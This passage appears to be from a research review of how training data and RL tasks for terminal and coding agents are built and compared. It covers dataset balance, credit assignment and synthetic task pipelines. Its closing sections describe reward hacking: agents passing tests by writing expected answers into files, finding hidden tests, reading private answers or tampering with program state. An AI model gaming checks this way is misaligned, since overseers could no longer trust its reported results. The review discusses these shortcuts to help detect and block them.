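| Category | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 24 | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| System administration | 9 | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Model training | 4 | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| File operations | 4 | 0.0% | 5.0% |
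| Scientific computing | 7 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A third of the collection consists of mathematics problems, yet the model solved no mathematics tasks. The collection also covers scientific computing and file operations, but the model's score fell to zero in scientific computing and rose only to 5.0% in file operations. These categories are small and may contain harder tasks. Still, a dataset can include a domain without including the situations that the benchmark tasks in that domain depend on.

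In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same mix of about 490,000 samples to train a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters. It scored 21.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 8.5% for an earlier model built on the same base. The terminal data can't explain the whole gain, because much else in the training also changed.

Their preliminary experiment on bug fixing is more informative about short examples. They combined full agent trajectories with "agentless" data, in which the model performs one part of a repair, such as finding the faulty code or writing a test, without working through an environment. Adding this data raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in a single attempt from 48.9% to 49.9%, and at least once in four attempts from 62.8% to 65.2%. The gains are small and reported without margins of error, but they suggest that single-step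 examples can usefully supplement long trajectories, even if they can't replace them.

### Designing a dataset for range

Developers who build tasks from software repositories get whatever subjects the repositories contain. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that such datasets often consist mostly of software engineering tasks, which make up 95% of SWE-smith and more than 60% of both TerminalTraj and CLI-Gym.

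To avoid this, they generated their own dataset, TMax, which has 13,565 tasks. For each task, they drew a value on each of nine axes and had a language model write a task to match.

| Axis | Options |
|---|---|
| Domain | 9 |
| Skill type | 4 to 7 per domain |
| Basic skills | 3 to 5 per task, from a list of 20 to 40 per domain |
| Persona (the user's role) | 6 to 18 per domain |
| Programming language | 8 |
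| Task complexity | 4, from a few commands to between 30 and 60 |
| Command complexity | 3, from shell commands only to commands, code and system services |
| Fixture (material supplied with the task) | 7, including plain text, audio, a compiled program and a group of connected services |
| Verifier | 5, including an exact match, a minimum score and requests to a running service |

The first three axes come from Pi and colleagues. The others add variety that a list of domains doesn't cover. Fixtures change the machine's starting state, and the agent must leave a service running if the verifier sends requests to it. Even without counting the skills, the axes allow more than 180,000 combinations, although many probably require much the same behaviour.

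Ivison and colleagues measure how evenly a dataset covers $N$ categories with a balance score:

$$\text{Balance} = \frac{e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tasks in category $i$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal, giving a score of 1. Multiplying the score by $N$ gives the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied. The next table shows this number for the nine domains and the average number of turns Gemini 3 Flash needed.

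| Dataset | Balance | Equivalent number of domains | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 0.997 | 9.0 | 31.5 |
| Endless Terminals | 0.481 | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| TerminalTraj | 0.363 | 3.3 | 15.1 |
| CLI-Gym | 0.283 | 2.5 | 43.8 |
| SWE-smith | 0.146 | 1.3 | 41.2 |

CLI-Gym and SWE-smith have the longest attempts and the narrowest range of tasks, so longer attempts don't always come with a wider range. The turn counts are specific to this model and harness. Zou and colleagues measured an average of only 9.7 turns for TMax under their own protocol. The balance scores also favour TMax, because they use the nine domains its tasks were drawn from. A dataset spread evenly over different subjects could score poorly.

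### Whether range explains the gains from length

The range of training tasks can't explain everything that researchers credit to length. In the cut-off experiment by Dang and colleagues, all the models trained on the same tasks and domains, yet later cut-offs still led to more successes, up to a point. Besides more text, the later turns added new commands, system states and behaviours. Length may help largely because it adds this variety within a task.

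In other experiments, the gains could plausibly come from the range of training tasks rather than their length. LiteCoder and TerminalHorizon differ from earlier datasets in both subject and length. The filter that removed trajectories with fewer than five turns may also have changed the mix of subjects, because bug fixes usually take more turns than questions with a short answer. A larger share of bug fixes could explain part of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, but would not so easily explain the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

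The bug-fixing sources have long trajectories but a narrow range of tasks. Students trained on them did well at fixing bugs but no better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than the student trained on single commands. For a developer who wants a general terminal agent, a few thousand tasks from several good sources are probably more useful than longer trajectories from one narrow source.

This advice rests mainly on Qwen3 models, which start with very low scores, and newer models may respond differently. Ivison and colleagues found that fine-tuning on existing datasets raised Qwen3-8B's performance by as much as 9 points but lowered Qwen3.5's by as much as 10. They suggest that Qwen3.5 was already too strong to benefit. However, Zou and colleagues and Li and colleagues each improved Qwen3.5-27B by fine-tuning it on deliberately lengthened tasks. A stronger model may already have learned most of what short,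 varied tasks can teach, and so have more to gain from long ones, but no experiment has compared short, varied tasks with long ones on such a model using the same teacher and subjects.

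## When short tasks suffice in reinforcement learning

The comparisons of length and range so far come mostly from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In a controlled comparison using reinforcement learning (RL), training on one of the simplest kinds of task gave the best results. This is the strongest evidence against the third premise, that a model trained on short tasks doesn't learn to make the decisions that long tasks require.

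### Eight sources, one starting model

Raoof and colleagues ran RL eight times from the same 8-billion-parameter model, changing only the source of the training tasks. The model attempted each task eight times and earned a reward only for attempts that passed the tests.

The best source, pymethods2test, consists of competitive-programming problems rewritten as single Python functions. A typical reference solution is about 20 lines long. The agent doesn't have to search a repository, edit several files or keep track of earlier changes to the machine.

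| RL tasks | Kind of task | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 23.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| pymethods2test | Single Python functions | 35.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| R2E-Gym | Bugs from real code changes | 28.7% | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron code | Mixed programming problems | 25.0% | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| Freelancer | Freelance jobs | 22.3% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
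| InferredBugs | Small bugs in Java and C# | 26.0% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| SWE-smith | Synthetic bugs | 24.3% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Code contests | Competitive programming | 23.7% | 13.8% | 7.9% |
| NL2Bash | Single commands | 21.0% | 14.5% | 6.7% |

Training on pymethods2test doubled the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and no other source clearly changed it. The other sources included NL2Bash and InferredBugs, the two datasets that Peng and colleagues criticised, as well as SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, whose repairs usually take many more turns. Neither short nor long tasks reliably improved the score. The model's average reward on InferredBugs rose from about 0.21 to 0.46 during training, so it did learn from those bugs, but that skill didn't carry over to terminal work.

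In the earlier ranking of SFT sources, pymethods2test came 85th of 95, so a developer who chose RL tasks by how well they worked for SFT would have discarded the best source for RL. Raoof and colleagues attribute its success to concise but challenging problems that all run in the same container.

The size of the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is uncertain. Raoof and colleagues repeated the pymethods2test run with small changes and got 13.5%, 12.4% and 8.6%. They describe the pipeline as reproducible to about two points, but only for averages over several benchmarks. The lowest score comes from a run labelled "10-step", so less training may partly explain it. At 8.6%, the gain over the starting model would be within the noise. The SWE-bench result is more certain, because even the worst repeat (31.3%) beat all seven other sources.

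The experiment's results for short tasks also depend on the starting model. Raoof and colleagues had already fine-tuned it on SWE-smith trajectories, in which a teacher searches, tests and repairs over many turns. When they skipped this stage and applied RL directly to Qwen3-8B, its Terminal-Bench 2.0 score rose only from 1.5% to 1.9%, and its SWE-bench score fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. Short tasks improved an agent that could already work over many turns, but they may not produce such an agent without that fine-tuning. All of these runs used 8-billion-parameter models.

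Combining SFT with RL on short problems was efficient. After SFT on 10,000 trajectories and RL on 5,000 short problems, the model scored 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The same base model scored 10.9% after SFT on 100,000 trajectories of at least five turns each. On the full SWE-bench Verified, however, the RL model scored 31.9%, while the model trained on 100,000 trajectories scored 38.9%.

### What the short problems changed

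Raoof and colleagues compared the model's attempts at 100 SWE-bench tasks before and after RL on pymethods2test, whose problems involve almost no accumulated state. The training made the model work longer on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve plenty of accumulated state. The average number of replies rose from 20.0 to 26.3, and the number of tool calls from 31.3 to 40.9. Phrases in which the model corrected itself became 81% more common. It solved 18 tasks it had failed before training and failed one it had previously solved.

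Much of the gain came from more attempts producing a score. The success rate among all attempts, including those that crashed or timed out, rose from 19% to 33%, but among attempts that produced a score it fell from 65% to 54%. These figures imply that the share of attempts that produced a score rose from about 29% to about 61%. Raoof and colleagues attribute the fall to the additional scored attempts being at harder tasks, which is plausible. But the model may have learned more about finishing within the limits than about repairing code.

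The model eventually became too persistent. The average training reward rose from 0.47 to 0.51, then collapsed to about 0.14 as the model's reasoning grew longer and about 80% of attempts timed out. Raoof and colleagues used a version saved before the collapse. Dang and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem in their 16K model.

Raoof and colleagues contrast this run with the one on freelance jobs, after which the agent used fewer turns and corrected itself less. They conclude that the choice of tasks can push a model towards either exploring more or taking fewer steps. However, they appear to have measured the model trained on freelance jobs on questions about company finances instead of SWE-bench. The same starting model corrected itself 0.63 times per attempt in one analysis and 19.7 times in the other, so the two sets of changes aren't comparable.

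### Short terminal tasks

The pymethods2test problems are programming exercises. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL also works with short tasks in the terminal. They automatically generated 3,255 tasks, ranging from single commands to short sequences, mostly for managing files, logs and data. The tasks are easy for a strong model. OpenAI's o3 attempted each task 16 times and succeeded every time on about half of them. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, the median trajectory had four turns.

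Gandhi and colleagues used a simple harness that accepts one command per turn. They trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Each attempt earned a single pass-or-fail reward and could last up to 16 turns in training and 64 in testing.

| Starting model | Held-out tasks of the same kind | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
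| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after OpenThoughts SFT | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B learned to solve more than half of the short tasks, a gain of 43 points, but solved only about one more task on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This suggests that short tasks don't teach everything that long ones need. The third model improved more, from about one task to about six. Its SFT data came from a different harness, so part of its gain may come from adjusting to the new one.

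An independent test makes that gain more convincing. Raoof and colleagues found that the Endless Terminals model scored 8.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while OpenThinker-Agent-v1, which had the same SFT stage but was then trained by RL on NL2Bash tasks, scored 3.7%. Both training sets consist of short tasks, so the difference probably comes from the range and quality of the tasks or from the training method.

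Gandhi and colleagues also examined the tasks that their best model never solved in five attempts. On 39% of them it got stuck repeating commands, and on 26% it ran out of turns, with some overlap. About half of the commands after the first error were distinct in successful attempts, compared with 18% in failed attempts with loops. One would expect these failures from training on short tasks, since a model trained with at most 16 turns gets no practice at turn 40. But Gandhi and colleagues didn't train a second model on longer tasks, which could have shown whether the loops would go away. Many of the other failures were in specialised fields such as cryptanalysis, where the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

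### Thirteen datasets, one recipe

Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of terminal tasks for RL. They trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on 13 datasets, including their own TMax, with the same recipe and no prior SFT. Each training step used eight tasks, with 32 attempts per task and at most 64 tool calls per attempt. The table shows the datasets for which they also measured length, using Gemini 3 Flash.

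| RL tasks | Mean turns per attempt | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 15.1 | 52.5% | 15.9% |
| Endless Terminals | 15.7 | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| TMax | 31.5 | 65.6% | 29.6% |
| SWE-smith | 41.2 | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| CLI-Gym | 43.8 | 61.6% | 24.6% |

Task length doesn't predict these scores. Endless Terminals and TerminalTraj tasks take about the same number of turns, but the two datasets' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ by more than 12 points. The short Endless Terminals tasks did as well as TMax within the margin of error (about 1.7 points on each score), and at least as well as the two longest datasets. The tasks that Li and colleagues deliberately lengthened scored 27.3%.

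The comparison also includes both sets of tasks that Peng and colleagues contrast. Training on LiteCoder's longer tasks gave 22.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and training on OpenThoughts' RL tasks, apparently the original NL2Bash ones, gave 22.7%. On the easier benchmark, the scores were 56.5% and 59.4%, respectively. In this setting, the longer tasks had no advantage over the shorter ones they were meant to improve on.

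Ivison and colleagues ran each dataset only once and chose the version of each model that did best on OpenThoughts-TBLite. The limit of 64 tool calls may also have cut off attempts at the longest tasks, which would hide some of those tasks' value. As the model improved, all its attempts succeeded on more and more of the short Endless Terminals tasks. Under this recipe, a task provides no training signal when all attempts at it have the same result, so filling a batch sometimes took seven times the minimum number of attempts.

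TMax's tasks are not short by this measure, and the model in training took 25 to 30 steps on them. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what short tasks can do, but they show how the gain from RL varies with the model's strength. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 rose from 1.9% to 5.3%, the 4-billion one from 15.5% to 24.6% and the 9-billion one from 20.5% to 29.6%. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much stronger model, stayed roughly level, at 43.6% before training and 43.9% after. The 9-billion model also improved on SWE-bench Verified, from 46.2% to 55.3%.

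### Why RL may differ from imitation

RL avoids exposure bias because the model trains on its own mistakes. Even with a 20-line function, it can submit something wrong, read the failed test and try again. In SFT on the same problem, the student copies a teacher that probably gets the function right the first time, so the student sees no examples of recovering from a mistake. This may be why pymethods2test was so poor for imitation and so good for RL, although no experiment has tested this explanation.

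Short tasks also make it easier to tell which actions earned the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. The simplest RL methods change the model in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

Every action in an attempt gets the same weight, $R-b$, where $R$ is the reward for the whole attempt and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward. If an agent succeeds half the time, then $b$ is 0.5, and each action in a successful attempt gets a weight of +0.5, including both the command that fixed the server and any useless commands before it. In a failed attempt, good and bad actions alike get −0.5, so only averaging over many attempts separates them.

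In a hypothetical example, one task has 5 turns and another has 100. At each turn the agent picks a good or a poor option with equal probability. In both tasks, picking only good options gives a 75% chance of success, picking only poor ones gives 25%, and every turn matters equally. Picking the good option instead of the poor one at a single turn then raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points in the short task and by half a point in the long one.

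Call this effect $\delta$. After $N$ attempts, about half include the good choice at a given turn and half the poor one. The difference in success rate between the two halves has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the true effect to be twice the standard error, the agent needs

$$N = \frac{4}{\delta^2}$$

attempts, which is 400 for the short task and 160,000 for the long one. Since each attempt at the long task also has 20 times as many turns, the total cost is 8,000 times as high.

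The long task needs so many attempts only because its reward depends slightly on every turn. If a single turn changed the chance of success by 10 percentage points, 400 attempts would be enough to detect the effect in either the short or the long task, although each attempt at the long task would still take more compute.

Success also becomes rare on long tasks, so fewer tasks give mixed results for methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compare several attempts at the same task. The last two rows of the table assume that an agent gets each turn right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error.

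| | 5 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to detect the effect of one choice | 400 | 160,000 |
| Success rate at 95% accuracy per turn | 77% | 0.6% |
| Tasks with both successes and failures in 16 attempts | 98% | 9% |

These advantages help only with decisions that come up in short tasks. An agent can learn to run the tests before it submits a function, and may then do the same on a server. But a five-turn task can't reward a step whose benefit appears only much later.

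### RL on long tasks

Developers who train on longer tasks try to make the reward more informative. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent credit for the share of tests it passed, plus a bonus for passing them all. With partial credit, the share of tasks whose attempts earned usefully different rewards rose from 49% to 86%.

Training Qwen3-8B on 560 system-administration, data and programming tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.1% to 10.7%, averaged over eight evaluations. The 560 tasks excluded those that were too hard for the model, and each attempt could last up to 30 turns. The score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, rose from 40% to 43%, a gain about as large as its margin of error.

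One of their examples resembles the nginx repair from the beginning. The agent had to install nginx, set up a log format, a rate limit and an error page, and start the server. The untrained model passed one of eight tests in 13 turns, and the trained one passed all eight in 15. They took nearly the same number of turns, but the trained model responded to problems shown in the machine's output, including missing administrator rights, an invalid configuration and a container without the usual service manager.

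The gain may depend on the harness. Raoof and colleagues tested a SETA model, which scored 1.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, below the 2.2% they measured for Qwen3-8B without further training. They cite SETA's January release, so they may have tested an earlier version.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 15,000 tasks from Li and colleagues' collection of lengthened tasks. The reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20, regardless of how many tests the task had. Passing 10 of 20 tests therefore earns 0.5, while passing two of four earns 0.1. The idea is that harder tasks have more tests and should earn a larger reward.

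To assign credit within an attempt, Yang and colleagues trained a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the history so far. The weight on each action is then

$$A_t = R - V(h_t)$$

where $V(h_t)$ is the prediction just before the action. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 until the agent finds a fault and 0.6 afterwards, and the attempt ends with a reward of 0.6. Every action up to the discovery gets +0.4, and the later ones get about zero. The method still can't separate the command that found the fault from the idle ones before it, but it no longer credits everything that came after.

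The value model seems to have helped. Yang and colleagues first tried GRPO, which has no value model, with the same tasks and reward. It scored 51.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after both 10 and 20 steps, compared with 56.2% for PPO after 10. They attribute this to long tasks on which all attempts get similar results, and to the resources needed to repeat each long task many times. Two checkpoints from one run are weak evidence, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

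The table compares T1 with the PPO run by Li and colleagues. In that run, they trained the 27-billion-parameter model from the same family on their lengthened tasks. The last column shows average partial credit.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.2% | 22.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after SFT | 47.9% | 28.3% | 22.4% |
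| Qwen3.5-27B after RL | 49.4% | 32.0% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B after SFT | 49.4% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| T1 (the same model after RL) | 64.0% | 38.0% | 27.9% |

The first column uses version 2.0 for the smaller model and version 2.1 for the larger one. Both models improved on every benchmark, so RL on long tasks works. These gains also came at a scale where Ivison and colleagues found none for Qwen3.6-27B with TMax. Stronger models may therefore need longer tasks, but the base models and training recipes differ too much to be sure.

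However, the gains were not concentrated on the longest tasks. RL raised the larger model's score by 30% relative to its starting value on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 18% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. For the smaller model, RL beat SFT on the first two benchmarks but not on the third. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments isolates the effect of the reward, because their runs also differ in tasks, starting point and other settings.

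T1's training attempts were also shorter than its description suggests. Yang and colleagues advertise more than 300 turns per task, but the average attempt grew from 10.4 turns to about 21 during training, a length typical of bug-fixing data. To save time, they started 560 attempts at each step and kept the first 512 to finish, so the slowest were the most likely to be left out.

In one evaluation on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the finished model averaged 94.4 turns, compared with 31.5 before RL. Training on attempts of about 20 turns had apparently led it to keep going for much longer, further evidence that training can carry over to longer work. The extra turns did not always help. The success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. On six unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, T1 used between 164 and 473 turns before it timed out.

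Their earlier runs come closest to testing how different RL tasks affect performance on very long work. RL on TMax raised the untrained 122-billion-parameter model from 18.9% to 20.3% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, and RL on the full set of lengthened tasks raised the fine-tuned model from 23.6% to 25.4%. The gains are almost equal, but the second run started from a better model and used partial credit. Neither Raoof and colleagues nor Gandhi and colleagues tested their models on that benchmark. Their results show that short tasks can improve small agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but not whether the same training would help with work that takes hundreds of turns.

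## How long training tasks are built and where they go wrong

Writing long training tasks by hand is expensive, so most of the datasets discussed so far come from pipelines in which language models write the tasks, solutions and tests.

### The five parts of a task

Peng et al. and Li et al. both use the task format of Harbor, a framework that starts the container, runs the agent and then runs the tests. A task in this format has five parts, shown here for the nginx repair described at the beginning.

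| Part | Contents | In the nginx example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The goal, in a text file | Serve `/srv/site` on port 8080 |
| Environment | A Dockerfile and any input files | nginx with a faulty configuration, and a site it can't read |
| Reference solution | A script that completes the task | Add the semicolon, start nginx, change the permissions |
| Verifier | Tests of the final state | Request the page and compare it with the file on disk |
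| Configuration | Limits on time, processors, memory and storage | Ten minutes, one processor |

The agent sees only the instruction and the environment. The reference solution shows the task is possible, and developers can run it to check whether the verifier accepts it.

All five parts have to agree, which is largely why long tasks take so much work to write by hand. If an author adds a step, the solution has to perform it, the environment has to support it, the tests have to check it, and the instruction has to mention it or hint at it. The author must also allow for valid solutions other than their own.

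Li and colleagues estimate that human-written tasks and successful trajectories cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per task. Their pipeline made 37,484 tasks for about five cents each, or roughly $1,900 in total. At $200 each, writing that many by hand would cost about $7.5 million.

### LiteCoder: starting from a domain name

Peng and colleagues start with only the name of a domain, such as networking. They write a prompt that describes a container and the layout of a task, including a checklist of six to ten items. They then add the marker that opens a user's turn and end the text there, so a chat model continues it by writing a request that a user might have made. A second prompt screens out tasks that are vague, need special hardware or an outside account, or would take an agent more than about an hour.

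Five stages then turn each request into a full task:

1. **Instruction.** A model rewrites the request so that every input and output has a fixed location and format, without hints about the solution.
2. **Environment.** It creates the input files and adds them to a standard Ubuntu container.
3. **Solution.** It writes a script that meets every requirement.
4. **Verifier.** It writes the tests.
5. **Configuration.** It estimates the time and computing resources that the task needs.

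At each stage, the model reads the logs from earlier stages so that it doesn't, for example, test for a file that isn't in the requirements.

The fourth stage is the most delicate. A model that has just seen one solution can easily write tests that only that solution passes. The prompt therefore prescribes four steps for every test. Suppose the task is to calculate an average response time and save it in a JSON file:

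- **Draft:** The model writes a test that the output file exists.
- **Attack:** It imagines a lazy agent that saves an empty file. The file would pass, so the model adds a comparison with the correct text, "0.1375".
- **Refine:** It imagines an expert who solves the task differently and writes "0.13750". This correct answer would fail, so the test is too strict.
- **Finalise:** It writes a test that reads the value as a number and allows a small rounding error.

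The prompt has the model simulate both the lazy agent and the expert, so the check depends on how accurately the model simulates them. At the end of each stage, an automatic check confirms only that the expected files exist.

### Recursive Synthesis: starting from a solution

Li and colleagues reverse the order. They lengthen the solution of an existing task and then change everything else to match. They began with 639 working tasks from TerminalWorld, a collection based on records of real terminal sessions, and ran 15 rounds. Each round has these steps:

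1. **Choose a change.** A program inspects the task's files and tools and selects one of 40 kinds of change that would suit them, such as a new configuration file or a fault to diagnose.
2. **Write a plan.** The plan lists the new requirement, the results to check, the clues available to the agent and the shortcuts that the tests must reject.
3. **Extend the solution.** A model adds the new work to the script, along with any software or files it needs.
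4. **Update the tests and then the instruction.** The instruction may not exceed 180 words or 1.6 times its previous length, which keeps it from turning into a recipe.
5. **Run it.** The reference solution must pass the tests in a fresh container. The model gets at most two rounds of repairs.
6. **Reuse it.** Accepted tasks become starting points for the next round, with limits on how many can descend from the same task.

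One of these tasks began as a ten-line script that compared two pairs of JSON files in three output formats. After one round, the agent had to read the list of comparisons from a configuration file. By the fifth round, that file contained errors that the agent had to diagnose and repair first. By the fifteenth, the input data was faulty too, and the agent had to reconcile the number of differences and pass the project's tests. The reference solution had by then grown to 347 lines.

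In a small pilot, the team compared both design choices by the share of new tasks whose reference solution passed the tests. Writing the instruction first and always starting from the original tasks gave 41.8%. Writing the solution first raised this to 65.9%, and also reusing accepted tasks raised it to 74.1%. This shows that solution-first tasks are more consistent, but not that they are fairer to other solutions, because tests written to match a script will accept that script.

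### TerminalHorizon: having an outsider attempt the task

A reference solution can pass its tests even if most of the task is already complete in the environment. To catch this, Zou and colleagues give the task to an agent that took no part in building it. The following invented example shows how their steps might apply to the git server from earlier sections.

1. **Research.** A planning agent looks for kinds of work that the dataset lacks, and a research agent reads documentation, code and reports of real problems. They settle on a git server whose pushes must update a website. The agent should have to write the publishing hook itself.
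2. **Build.** A third agent writes all five parts of the task. To make the container realistic, it includes a finished hook that only needs to be made executable.
3. **Challenge.** The outside agent gets only the instruction and the environment. It runs `chmod`, pushes a page and finishes in four turns, with every test passed.
4. **Find the gap.** A reviewer compares the attempt with the planned work and traces the missing work to the supplied hook. If the outside agent had quickly written a good hook of its own, the reviewer would have left the task alone.
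5. **Rebuild.** The building agent removes the hook but keeps the documentation. A new outside agent now has to write one, discovers that nginx can't read the copied files, and corrects the permissions.
6. **Expand.** Another agent adds a requirement with the same goal: if a push breaks the site, the server must restore the last working version. It first confirms that the old solution doesn't already do this. The work now depends on whether the agent's own hook kept earlier versions, so it may have to return to a decision from many turns before.

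An accepted expansion can be expanded again.

It can be hard to design a task that requires the planned work. In one task from Zou and colleagues, an agent had to recover a service built on RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs, after a network fault had split its three servers. No message could be lost or take effect twice. The task took five rebuilds and six challenges. In the first version, the environment included a command that repaired the network, and the programs' automatic retries handled most of the remaining recovery. They removed the command and replaced the independent messages with 27 workflows, each with eight ordered steps.

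The outside agents still finished the task without the planned message recovery. In one run no message was in doubt, and in another a program could still reach its queue despite the fault. The fault had consequences only after the builders connected a program to a server on the wrong side of the split. One rejected message then blocked the later steps of its workflow, and the agent had to find the stored copy and resend it under its original identifier.

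The expansions can also make one part of a task depend on another. One task, to schedule ten activities at a hotel, went through three expansions, which added travel times, a closed hall and shared equipment. In the last version, a mobile display is free at 16:30 but needs 55 minutes to take down, move and set up. It can't be ready before 17:25, so a workshop planned for 17:15 has to be rescheduled.

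These are selected examples. Zou and colleagues didn't train a model on tasks made without the challenge or without the expansions, so it is unclear how much either contributes to their results.

### Other starting points

Five other systems differ mainly in what they start from. SETA adjusts the difficulty and variety of existing terminal environments. Terminal-World starts from agent skills, which are reusable written procedures for particular jobs. Meta-Task makes building a task a terminal task in itself, so that an agent can write and test the parts in a container. TerminalTraj builds containers for existing software repositories and generates tasks to run inside them. In CLI-Gym, an agent breaks a working environment, and the task is to repair it. Of the five, CLI-Gym most directly produces the faulty starting states that generic containers lack.

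### Harder descriptions and stronger teachers

It takes much less work to make tasks harder by having a language model rewrite their descriptions. Raoof and colleagues tested six variants of this method with their standard procedure. The table shows three.

| Change to the descriptions | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 17.2% | 9.0% |
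| Make the task harder | 10.7% | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Add constraints | 24.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| Add constraints, then make it harder | 17.3% | 17.6% | 9.4% |

None of the variants reliably beat the original descriptions. Making the tasks harder left both terminal scores about the same but halved the score on SWE-bench Verified, a drop far larger than the margin of error. New wording can raise the demands on an agent without giving it anything new to discover, so this result isn't direct evidence against the methods of Li and colleagues or Zou and colleagues, which also change the environment.

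Once a task is built, a teacher model has to attempt it. Raoof and colleagues had five teachers attempt the same mix of tasks and trained a separate student model on each teacher's attempts.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5 | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
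| GLM-4.6 | 26.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest of the five on these benchmarks, was the worst teacher on all three. The experiment doesn't explain why. A very capable model may make too few mistakes for a student to see how to recover from them, or take steps that an 8-billion-parameter model can't reproduce. It may also reveal less of its reasoning. The result doesn't mean that weaker teachers are generally better, since GLM-4.6 did no better than GLM-4.7 on any of the benchmarks.

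The choice of teacher also makes it difficult to judge the three construction methods by their trained models, because each team used different teachers.

### Tests that accept wrong work or reject sound work

Even careful human authors write faulty tests, as the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 show. Automated pipelines produce far more tests than anyone can read.

The most detailed figures come from Li and colleagues' audit of their own tasks. In the last round, the tests in a typical task covered 57% of the requirements in the instruction, up from 42% in the first, so an agent could ignore some requirements and still pass. The audit also rated 63.5% of last-round tasks as protected against hidden checks, up from 38.2%. This suggests that more than a third of the tasks may still test for something the instruction doesn't make clear, although their acceptance rule forbids this.

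Hidden checks would also make the tasks look harder than they are. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that wrote the tasks, solved 90% of first-round tasks within four attempts but only 2.5% of last-round tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, met at least 90% of the checks on 72% of the original tasks and on 7% of last-round ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the tasks became much harder. They are probably largely right, since GPT-5.6 Sol also fails most of the tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. But tests that reject sound work would also lower the scores. Experts could distinguish the two causes by reading a sample of failed attempts.

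The evidence that LiteCoder's tests are sound is indirect. Peng and colleagues argue that they must be, because preference training based on them improved the smallest model. That model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 4.8% to 6.1%, but this gain is smaller than the 1.8 points by which the earlier score varied between runs. Its score on Terminal-Bench 1.0 fell slightly.

The effect of a faulty test depends on how developers use it. In RL, it directly rewards or punishes the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues also used only successful attempts for SFT, where a faulty test selects bad examples. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model review each trajectory without seeing its test result. The reviewer kept 2,852 of 3,070. On a sample of 100 tasks, the teacher passed the tests in only half of its attempts. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, at least 46%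 of the kept trajectories had failed their tests. The student therefore trains on many honest but unfinished attempts, and the quality of this data depends on the reviewer's judgement.

### Shortcuts

Agents sometimes pass tests without doing the work, for example by writing the expected answer into a file or by finding the hidden tests. They tried such shortcuts in some of the failed attempts in SWE-Marathon. In training, a successful shortcut is worse than a failure, because RL makes the shortcut more likely and SFT teaches the student to copy it.

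Developers block shortcuts at different points. Peng and colleagues use the imaginary lazy agent to block them when writing the tests. Li and colleagues require at least four separate checks per task: that the agent found the evidence, that the intermediate results are valid, that the final result is correct, and that it didn't come from a shortcut. Zou and colleagues also look for shortcuts afterwards, and their reviewer drops trajectories in which the agent read private answers, tampered with a program's internal state or bypassed a required interface. None of the three papers reports how many shortcuts were found, so we can't tell which approach works best.

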